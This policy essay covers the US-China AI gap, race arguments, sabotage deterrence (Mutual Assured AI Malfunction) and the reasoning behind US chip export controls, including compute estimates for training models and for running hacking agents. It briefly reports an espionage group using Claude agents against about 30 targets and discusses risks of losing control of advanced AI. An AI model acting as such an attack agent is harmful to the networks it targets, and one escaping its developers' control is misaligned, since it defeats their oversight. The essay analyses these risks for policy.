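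News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top models at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, also a record low. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

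These figures need not conflict. On Epoch AI's index, the summer gap of 5.2 points was about 3 percent of Claude Fable 5's score and more than four months of progress. The percentage makes the gap look small, but it depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap between the same models would be 8 percent.

### What the gap does not show about military power

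An index of general ability doesn't measure how well models perform a military mission. It covers only models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out secret military systems and models that companies keep for their own use. It also doesn't show how many copies of a model a country can run, what data its armed forces have, or whether their officers trust the output.

Suppose American units need three years to bring a new model into service and Chinese units need two. If China gets an equally good model six months after the United States, Chinese units will be using it after 30 months and American units after 36. The country that had its model first would then have the worse-equipped army for half a year. These times are invented, but adoption delays can easily be longer than a lead of four to seven months. Someone who infers military strength from the index therefore also needs evidence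 about adoption.

### How a small lead could become decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a strong reason for urgency. It describes a hypothetical company that builds an AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. The copies design a better generation of AI, which designs the next. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

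Suppose the leader starts this process *L* months before its rival can, and the process makes research *s* times as fast. By the time the rival starts, the leader has made *s* × *L* months of progress at the old pace. With a lead of six months and a tenfold speed-up, that is 60 months, or five years. With the speed-up of 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic in November 2026, the same lead would give only about ten months of progress.

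The rival would still be six months behind if it then improved at the same speed. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use those six months to do something the rival cannot later undo. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest possibilities such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. They distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at a state's mercy, from weapons that would let the state dominate its rivals without overcoming their nuclear deterrent.

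Each of these weapons needs its own analysis, because a country that can design a weapon quickly can't necessarily build, test and deploy it quickly. Another of their examples, an ocean in which submarines can't hide, would probably require a country to build and install new sensors. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so it is a more plausible use of a six-month lead. But it would have to work against many different networks at once, including some that aren't connected to the internet.

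Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI research would speed up so much. They expect diminishing returns, because models have so far improved by roughly equal steps each time developers multiplied the computing power by the same factor. They also expect shortages of chips and electricity. These are good reasons to doubt that research could keep accelerating for long, but they are weaker evidence against a short burst, because AI researchers might find methods that use the same chips much better. A short burst might be all the leader needs.

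### Why rivals might attack the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues do not conclude that the United States should race for a monopoly, because they expect a rival to sabotage the attempt. The rival would have a reason to do so whether or not the leader kept control of its AI. If the leader lost control, every country would be in danger, and if it kept control, the rival's survival would depend on the leader's goodwill.

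A rival country could begin by spying on an AI project, then secretly corrupt the training of the model, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They also reject removing all limits on AI companies, a policy that people often defend by saying the country must win.

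The standoff depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time. Pruet and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe little. If so, a country in the lead might expect to escape sabotage, and a rival might attack the wrong project.

Pruet and colleagues explain that the temptation to attack depends on how AI improves. In their example, one country leads and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's programme. If AI improves steadily as developers spend more, the weaker country loses something by waiting, but not enough to justify an attack. If a little more spending suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may be worse for the weaker country than fighting.

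The difference is easy to express in numbers. Let *q* be the probability, in the weaker country's view, that the leader will gain the advantage, *H* the harm this would do to the weaker country, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent it, and *c* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile if

*q* × *s* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose *q* is 50 percent, *s* is 60 percent and *c* is 20 on some scale of harm. In the gradual case *H* might be 5, so an attack would prevent an expected harm of only 1.5, which is far less than *c*, and would be foolish. In the abrupt case *H* might be 100, so an attack would prevent an expected harm of 30, which is more than *c*. With *H* at 100 and *s* and *c* unchanged, an attack looks worthwhile whenever the weaker country puts *q* above one in three.

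Since *q* is a belief, what politicians say can change it. A leader who announces that the country is about to achieve permanent dominance gives its rival a reason to strike, even if the announcement is only a slogan. Arbel and Tokson similarly warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side treats the other's investment as a threat and responds with its own. Inspections, or an agreement to keep rough parity, could reduce *q*. So the abrupt case gives the strongest reason to hurry, but also a strong reason to reassure the rival.

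Epoch AI's steady trend up to the summer fits the gradual case, but an average of many tests can hide a jump in one skill, such as the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network. Pruet and colleagues describe a third possibility, "spiky" AI, extraordinary in narrow areas such as hacking and ordinary elsewhere. A rival would then mainly fear one ability, and a government could respond to that ability directly, for example by repairing the networks it threatens.

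### The three assumptions behind deregulating to win

Abiri examines the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation really slows development, and that arriving first adds more security than the lack of rules takes away. Abiri concludes that all three assumptions fail. The evidence on the first two is mixed, and the third depends on which race the speaker has in mind.

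**A durable lead.** Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which reports that when users compared answers from the top American and Chinese models, the American model's lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap on a general-knowledge test fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, although American companies attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year and Chinese companies $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper computing, openly published models and researchers who change employers.

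Some of this convergence is an effect of the tests. The best models were by then close to full marks on the general-knowledge test, so their scores could not differ much. Epoch AI's index, which avoids much of this problem, shows a short but persistent lead. Chinese companies kept matching American models that were several months old, while American companies kept releasing better ones. Abiri is therefore right that a rival can soon copy any particular advance, but wrong to infer that the lead disappears. Someone who wants to "win first" needs a lead that keeps growing until the country can safely stop and write the rules. The record does not show such a lead, and there is little reason to expect one outside the abrupt case.

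Arbel and Tokson go further, arguing that the leader's speed helps its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. But competitors now knew that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic has also reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, for use in distillation. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but attribute those leads to factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

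Both of their AI examples depended on public access to a model. A company that kept its best system secret and used it only for research, as in the scenario that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, would give away much less. Spies might still steal the system, so the argument is a good reason to improve security at AI companies, but it is weaker as proof that no lead could last.

**Does regulation slow companies down?** Abiri argues that good rules often help companies. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, it authorised them 40 percent faster than usual, and they raised 15 percent more funding. The median time for American regulators to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri points out that China regulates AI too. Chinese officials held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE for about six months while they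 assessed its security.

These examples show that some regulation is faster than other regulation, but not that any regulation is faster than none. A drug review of 9.9 months would be longer than the whole American lead in models, and ERNIE's six months would use up most or all of it. The firms that the British regulator accepted may also have been unusually promising. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be costly, citing American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

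The size of the delay therefore depends on the particular rule. A two-week test before each release would use up at most about a tenth of a lead of four and a half months, and could use up less because the company can train its next model in the meantime. A licence that takes a year could use up the whole lead. Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models later passed their assessment within weeks, once companies knew what documents to supply, so the delay from a rule may also shrink with practice. To support Cruz's conclusion, someone would have to name the European-style rule, estimate the delay in months and subtract any delay that Chinese rules impose on Chinese companies.

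**A net strategic benefit.** Supporters of racing say that a much stronger country deters attack, and that a democracy should build the most powerful AI before an authoritarian state does. They also say researchers can learn to control advanced AI only by working with it. Abiri replies that building such a system first without safeguards gives the same abilities to everyone who can steal or copy it. He also argues that compulsory testing and release in stages would give safety researchers more chances to study advanced models. Biologists accepted limits on genetic engineering in 1975 and still made rapid progress.

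Abiri's evidence for this part is weaker. He says the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta published those weights deliberately. He seems to mean the leak of the first Llama model in March 2023. He also says deregulation puts biological weapons within everyone's reach, which goes far beyond the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where models did not clearly help beginners. His general argument still holds despite these errors, because a stolen model would help whoever stole it. But it supports rules about security and dangerous abilities better than it supports regulation in general.

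Whether a rule is worth the delay also depends on how AI improves. In the gradual case, a two-week delay does little harm to security, so even a modest reduction in risk justifies the rule. In the abrupt case, two weeks might matter a great deal, but the test might matter a great deal too, because the system would be far more dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A speaker who relies on the abrupt case to show the value of winning should use the same case to estimate the danger of winning carelessly. Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI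 that doesn't reliably do what people intend, but he gave no estimate of either risk.

### Who uses race arguments

Companies often invoke the race when they lobby. In February 2025 the US government asked for advice on its AI policy, and Abiri examined the replies companies sent in March. OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security, and it proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a global competition and asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a similar argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

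The same premise can support more oversight. Anthropic also stressed competition with China in its reply, and both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly. The argument also appears in China, where leaders speak of seizing the high ground in AI. In July 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license every generative AI service in advance, though they kept security assessments and strict content rules.

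Abiri thinks race arguments persist partly because they serve companies that want less regulation. That may explain why people hear them so often, but it doesn't make them false. A company that would save money if a rule were repealed may still be right that the rule delays it by three months. Similarly, someone could dismiss Abiri because he teaches at Peking University, but that wouldn't show whether his figures are correct.

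A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. OpenAI and Google know better than outsiders how long their safety tests and legal reviews take, and they have a reason to exaggerate those times. A legislator could ask them when each recent model finished training, passed its tests and went on sale, and then check how much of the delay came from a legal requirement.

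## Checking whether limits on AI chip exports follow from the security claims

A government that believes it is in a race can also try to slow its rival down. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 by restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, and defenders of the restrictions often say that American chips help China's military. The chips almost certainly help a little, since any army can use better computers. But this justifies the restrictions only if they prevent the dangerous use, do so better than the alternatives, and do more good than harm.

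### Whether a measure fits a claim

For an export control, *r*, the share of the expected damage that a policy prevents, depends on three other quantities:

*r* = *b* × *e* × (1 − *s*).

Here *b* is the share of expected damage that depends on getting the restricted item in the amounts the rule covers, and *e* is the share of attempts to get it that enforcement stops. Some buyers who fail will find a substitute, such as a Chinese chip or a method that needs fewer chips, and *s* is the share of the lost capability they recover this way.

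Suppose the expected damage is $10 billion, *e* is 60 percent and *s* is 50 percent. If the dangerous use needs a very large number of chips, *b* might be 80 percent. The control then prevents 24 percent of the damage, or $2.4 billion. If a few chips are enough, *b* might be 5 percent and the benefit only $150 million. A control that costs $1 billion is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second, even with perfect enforcement.

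A measure that passes this test can still be worse than another. If repairs to vulnerable networks cost $200 million and prevent a fifth of the same damage, their net benefit is $1.8 billion, compared with $1.4 billion for the export control. But a government can do both, so it should ask how much damage the control would prevent after the repairs. The control would then prevent 24 percent of the remaining $8 billion, or $1.92 billion, which is still more than it costs.

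### The official reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, publishes its reasons with its rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computers to speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and track its own citizens. It also says that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of linking civilian industry with the armed forces, made it harder to tell which items were for military use. BIS announced that it would deny most licence applications by default.

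The most specific evidence in the 2022 rule concerned supercomputers. BIS had already blacklisted four Chinese organisations over supercomputers that it believed helped with nuclear weapons work. Simulating a nuclear explosion is a different task from training or running an AI model, and the rule controlled supercomputer parts separately.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then tightened the limits by changing the performance thresholds, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just within the old ones. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covered more chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for chip exports worldwide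 and for exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also warned companies that using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend models, could break American rules.

Other decisions in 2025 allowed more sales to China. In April the government had stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, without a licence. In July it agreed to grant the licences, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. Under it, BIS considers each application on its merits, the seller has to certify that the sale will not delay any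 American order, and China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do. BIS justified the change by "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and added that the conditions would keep China's computing capability from overtaking America's, but it did not tie that lead to any mission.

Chinese companies also had a legal way around the limits. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, so a company that could not buy a chip could rent the same chip in a foreign data centre. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go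 to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on.

BIS reasoned that large amounts of computing power can train and run advanced models, which could help a hostile state develop weapons, spy on or disrupt networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. In 2022 it had mostly described what the Chinese armed forces were doing with computers, but by November 2026 it was mainly worried about what general-purpose models could do for them. These two kinds of use require very different numbers of chips.

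### Four claims in one sentence

"Chips help China's military" can mean at least four things:

1. Chinese forces run weapons software on them, for example to find vehicles in drone video.
2. Chinese forces or their suppliers use them to train specialised military models, such as one that recognises ships by their sound.
3. Chinese companies use them to train frontier models, which the military can then use.
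4. Chinese agencies use them to run large numbers of AI agents that break into foreign networks.

The number of chips that each of these needs comes from a short calculation. An operation is one addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 of them per second at the precision that developers usually choose for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, in which one chip performs 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations. The number of chips for a 90-day training run is therefore

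chips = training operations / (3.1 × 10^21).

A run of 10^26 operations, roughly the scale associated with a frontier model, needs about 32,000 chips, while a recognition model that takes 10^22 operations needs about three. Renting an Nvidia B300, a newer and faster chip, cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even at that price, three chips would cost about $47,000 for 90 days, and 32,000 would cost about $500 million. The average Chinese military AI contract of 2023 and 2024, at about $256,000, would have paid for sixteen chips for 90 days.

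Running weapons software takes even less computing power. Suppose a model needs 10^11 operations to search one image and must search 30 images per second from each of 100 drones. That comes to 3 × 10^14 operations per second, less than one data-centre chip provides. The software often runs on a small processor in the drone itself, so a limit on data-centre chips doesn't affect it.

For agents, the answer depends on how many count as "large numbers". A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token needs about 10^11 operations per token. A chip could in theory generate 4,000 tokens per second, but generating text is slower than training because the chip often has to wait for data from memory, so suppose it generates 1,000. If each agent generates 50 tokens per second, one chip can run 20 agents.

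| Use | Example | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Running weapons software | Video from 100 drones | Less than 1 |
| Training a military model | Recognition model, 10^22 operations in 90 days | 3 |
| Training a larger military model | 10^24 operations in 90 days | 320 |
| Training a frontier model | 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 |
| Running agents | 1,000 at once | 50 |
| Running agents | 1 million at once | 50,000 |

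The espionage group that used Claude in September 2025 had about 30 targets. Running ten agents for each target would have required about 15 chips, but the group needed none of its own because Claude ran on Anthropic's servers.

### What the new limit can reach

BIS defines a significant amount of computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) converts this to about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

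A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s without anyone needing a licence gets about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, so the limit tightly constrains the training of frontier models. But the same company could train the recognition model in about nine hours and the larger military model in 39 days. Lowering the limit from 750 chips to 75 would still leave enough computing power to train the recognition model, and would extend the licence requirement to many harmless customers.

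A company might try to get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of 45 data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share resources and balance work across a network. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so data centres that cooperate on a training run would probably count as linked. Agents that attack different victims don't need to exchange anything, so 45 separate clusters could run 630,000 of them under the assumptions above without any cluster exceeding the limit. The rule therefore fits the claim about training much better than the claim about agents, although BIS cites both training and running models as reasons for it.

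The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The exemption is sensible for that use, but an operator can switch the same chips to another use within minutes, so its effectiveness depends on how well the chips' use is checked.

The January rule on the H200 fits the training claim less well. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. If Nvidia shipped a million of them to American customers, the cap would allow half a million to go to China, enough for fifteen 10^26 runs at the same time. BIS can refuse individual licences, and applicants have to show that the chips are not for military users. But that condition addresses military training, which takes only a few chips, and doesn't limit how many frontier models civilian companies may train.

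### What the controls have done so far

Many chips have reached China anyway. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have arrived there. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. Some may have come with a licence, and they presumably belong to many owners. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, *e* has been well below 100 percent, and China as a whole has had enough chips for frontier training for some time.

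Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, features in most discussions of chip smuggling. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. But Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its rules. Counting all $12 billion as smuggling would therefore be a mistake, and better customs checks would not have stopped the rentals.

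The rule on ownership also caused confusion. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that since November 2023 they have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the buyer is in another country. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in places like Malaysia had been able to get the chips anyway. Exporters still needed the rule explained after two and a half years, so it had probably been stopping fewer sales than it appeared to.

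China also makes its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If each did half as much useful work as an H100, a year's output would be enough for about three training runs of 10^26 operations at once. Output has presumably grown since. But Chinese developers do not seem to regard these chips as a full replacement for Nvidia's. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out almost four years after the first controls.

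Delayed models are the best evidence that the limits hurt. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, and one source expected the new rule to push the release into early 2027 or later. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Tencent has postponed its next model and that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the American restrictions.

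These reports need careful reading because the rule had been in force for only a week when they appeared, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027 to obtain a licence. Moonshot's delay is a prediction that depends on the company losing all foreign computing power. Z.ai was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. A few days after the rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, Z.ai has found a partial substitute for computing power.

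Doubling the interval between Moonshot's releases also adds less to its lag than "twice as slow" suggests. If Moonshot trails the frontier by *g* months on each release day and releases a model every *I* months, the gap grows from *g* to *g* + *I* as the frontier advances between releases, and averages *g* + *I*/2. Doubling *I* from six to twelve months therefore adds three months to the average gap and six to the largest one. That is a considerable effect compared with an American lead of four to seven months. The gap would grow more if Moonshot's models were also further behind on release day.

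### Better algorithms

Chip controls lose some of their effect when developers learn to do more with each chip. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This figure is easier to believe because it is inconvenient for Anthropic's position in support of strict chip controls.

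It also shows how quickly a fixed threshold can become outdated. The abandoned framework of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Less than two years later, most of one leading company's new models would have been below that threshold.

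*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large groups of chips, because dangerous models might soon need too few chips for anyone to notice. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the strongest ones could have used more. Nesov is right about the wording, so the figure is not an upper limit for the strongest models.

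A training run of 3 × 10^25 operations still needs about 9,600 chips for 90 days, thirteen times the new rental limit. But if better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips now would take about 1,200 in three years and 400 in four. A Chinese company could then train a model of the same ability on rented chips without a licence.

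Whether that matters depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as taking over an ordinary company's network, the controls only postpone it, and they help only if defenders use the time. If the danger is that China's best model becomes better than America's, the controls can still help, because both sides benefit from better algorithms and the side with more chips can still train a stronger model. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, so a shortage of chips may slow the progress that would make up for it. The statement therefore weakens the case for controls as a permanent barrier more than the case for controls as a way to preserve a lead.

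### The case for the controls

The strongest argument for the limits is the claim about frontier models. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, and buying or renting that many is hard to hide and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese companies reportedly expect to suffer if they lose access. Military-civil fusion strengthens the argument because one general-purpose model may serve both civilian and military purposes, so the government can't rely on separating the two. If it limits the total number of chips, it doesn't have to guess who will use them.

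Supporters of the controls can also argue that a chip shortage affects everything a Chinese laboratory does. Even if China has enough chips for several frontier runs, it also needs those chips to serve customers and run experiments. A government could seize them for one urgent project, but other projects would then suffer. This argument doesn't require the controls to make a Chinese frontier model impossible, and they plainly haven't.

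The total number of chips limits how many attacks China can run at once with AI agents, as supporters of export limits could argue, but this limit matters only for very large operations, such as attacking thousands of organisations in the opening hours of a war. If a median attack on a simulated company network costs $168, as it did when GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, China will run out of good targets or human supervisors for ordinary espionage before it runs out of chips.

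Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to restrict remote access, called renting chips through the cloud "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. His argument about enforcement shows that banning sales without limiting rentals makes little sense, but not that the ban on sales was worthwhile.

### The case against them

In 2025 Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, argued that China's armed forces would avoid American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. This is plausible for chips that run software inside a weapon that has to work for twenty years. It is less convincing for training military models, since a model keeps working after the supply of chips has stopped, and some Chinese military tenders asked for American chips by name. The small number of chips involved is a better reason to doubt that export limits would prevent either use.

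Huang also argued that bans give Huawei the Chinese market. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia's chips write their software for Huawei's, and their purchases pay for its research. In the formula, *s* then rises over time, until American companies have lost their Chinese customers and the controls no longer deny China anything. This is the best objection to using the controls against frontier training. The evidence so far is mixed. Chinese companies were still renting Nvidia chips on a large scale in 2026, but restricting rentals gives them another reason to switch.

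Nvidia also argues that the United States gains influence if the world's developers depend on American technology. It does, but this influence is mostly the ability to threaten to withhold chips, and each time Washington carries out the threat, Chinese companies learn not to depend on American chips. A defender of sales should say what Washington would use this influence to obtain.

The costs go beyond Nvidia's revenue. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. That figure overstates the loss, because data centres can find other customers. The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7 percent between the end of October and late November, which may mean that other customers are already getting the computing power more cheaply.

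Retaliation could do more damage. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, and in November it suspended the extension for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China for its part agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. Weapons and chip factories need these materials. An export control that leads China to withhold them could make the United States less secure, so the cost *K* should include that risk. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

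### Which claim supports which control

| Claim | What it supports | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Running weapons software | Controls on sales to named military units and suppliers; countermeasures against the weapons | Weapons that depend on a large data centre while they fight |
| Training military models | The same | Evidence that useful military models need 10^25 operations or more |
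| Training frontier models | Limits on large sales and large rentals, together with limits on chipmaking equipment | Chinese companies keeping pace on Chinese chips, or with fewer than about a thousand chips |
| Running many agents | Faster repairs and closing abusive accounts; a limit on total computing power only if the mission needs hundreds of thousands of agents | Evidence that success rises steeply with the number of agents |

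Only the claim about frontier models strongly supports limits on quantity, and it supports the November rule better than the January one. A government that thinks 750 rented chips in Malaysia should require a licence needs a good reason to approve tens of thousands of H200s for a customer in Shanghai. One such reason could be that the sales slow Huawei more than they help Chinese developers, but BIS would have to estimate both effects. The same claim also supports the limits on chipmaking equipment, because they keep *s* from rising. It also supports protection against distillation, which burdens few people other than developers who copy models and has apparently delayed Z.ai already.

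The claims about weapons software and military training justify refusing to sell to the armed forces, since refusing takes little effort and there is no reason to make their work easier. They do not justify a limit on civilian purchases, because a smuggler can carry three chips in a suitcase and many civilian companies could lend the army a few of theirs. Money would do more good if spent on decoys, quieter submarines and other ways of defeating the systems that the models would guide.

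The claim about frontier models can be tested over the next few months. Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, so on Moonshot's usual schedule its successor would follow around January 2027. KIberblick does not expect it until mid-2027 if the company loses its foreign computing power. One release date would be weak evidence, because a model can be late for other reasons, such as distillation having become harder at the same time. A better test would compare Chinese companies that rented many chips abroad with those that rented few. If the heavy renters fall further behind after February 17, the rule is probably working. If both groups slow down equally, something else is the more likely cause. If neither slows down, Chinese companies have found the chips elsewhere or no longer need so many.

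## Deciding when evidence is secret or time is short

Nobody will know before spring whether the limit on rented chips works, and the government can wait for the answer. But officials have to make some other decisions within hours, on evidence they cannot publish. Someone could reasonably object that requiring claims to name a system, capability, actor and mission is too strict for those cases.

### The case against demanding precision

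If an intelligence agency explains how it knows that a foreign group has obtained a model, it may expose an informant. Describing how to get past a model's safeguards helps anyone who wants to get past them. An official with excellent evidence may therefore give only a vague warning, and a government that ignored every vague warning would ignore some well-founded ones.

Harm can also come before proof, because the clearest evidence that a model enables a new kind of attack is a successful attack. Some mistakes are permanent, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. A large uplift trial might end after the model it tested has gone out of use.

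Calls for more detail can also be used to delay action. Tobacco companies kept asking for more proof that smoking causes cancer long after the evidence was good enough to act on. An AI company that dislikes a rule can keep selling while it asks which attacker and network the government has in mind and finds a gap in every answer.

These are good reasons to act without certainty, but a claim can be precise even when its probability is uncertain. "There is a 5 to 20 percent chance that a foreign intelligence service will use this model to shut down a regional power grid within a year" includes all four parts and expresses a lot of doubt, without revealing a source or method. If the actor's name is secret, the official can publish a category, such as "a foreign intelligence service", and give the name to a reviewer with a security clearance.

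Someone who suspects that a critic is requesting more detail to delay a decision can ask the critic which answer would change that decision. If none would, the government can act first and fill in the detail later.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a measure costs $2 billion a year, and the attack it might prevent would do $100 billion of damage. The measure pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the attack by at least

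$2 billion / $100 billion = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

An official can use this figure without knowing the exact probability of an attack. If experts' estimates range from 5 to 20 percent a year and the measure would halve the risk, it would lower the probability by 2.5 to 10 percentage points. The measure is worthwhile across that whole range, so the official doesn't need to wait for a better estimate. If the estimates start at 1 percent, the reduction could be as small as half a point, and the disagreement affects whether the measure is worthwhile. If the probability is below 2 percent, even a measure that prevented every attack would cost more than it saved.

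The size of the harm matters just as much. If a speaker estimates the harm at $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, the required reduction falls to 0.02 percentage points, which almost any measure can achieve in theory. A government may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from, as people do when they buy insurance. But it should say how much more, and why it believes the harm would be so large.

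The same method works in an emergency. Suppose a warning may be false, but if it is true, the measure lowers the yearly probability by 5 percentage points. Finding out whether the warning is true takes a two-week test. In that time the measure costs about $77 million and, if the warning is true, prevents about $192 million of expected damage. Acting before the test is therefore worthwhile if the warning is at least 40 percent likely to be true.

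That threshold is the same for two weeks as for two years, as long as costs and risks are spread evenly over time. A two-week measure needs equally strong evidence, but if the warning is false, it wastes $77 million instead of $2 billion every year. Costs are often uneven, however. If a sudden shutdown also causes $100 million of immediate disruption, the threshold for two weeks rises to 92 percent. The threshold falls if attackers are likely to strike in the first few days, before anyone has repaired the weakness.

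### The order of June 12, 2026

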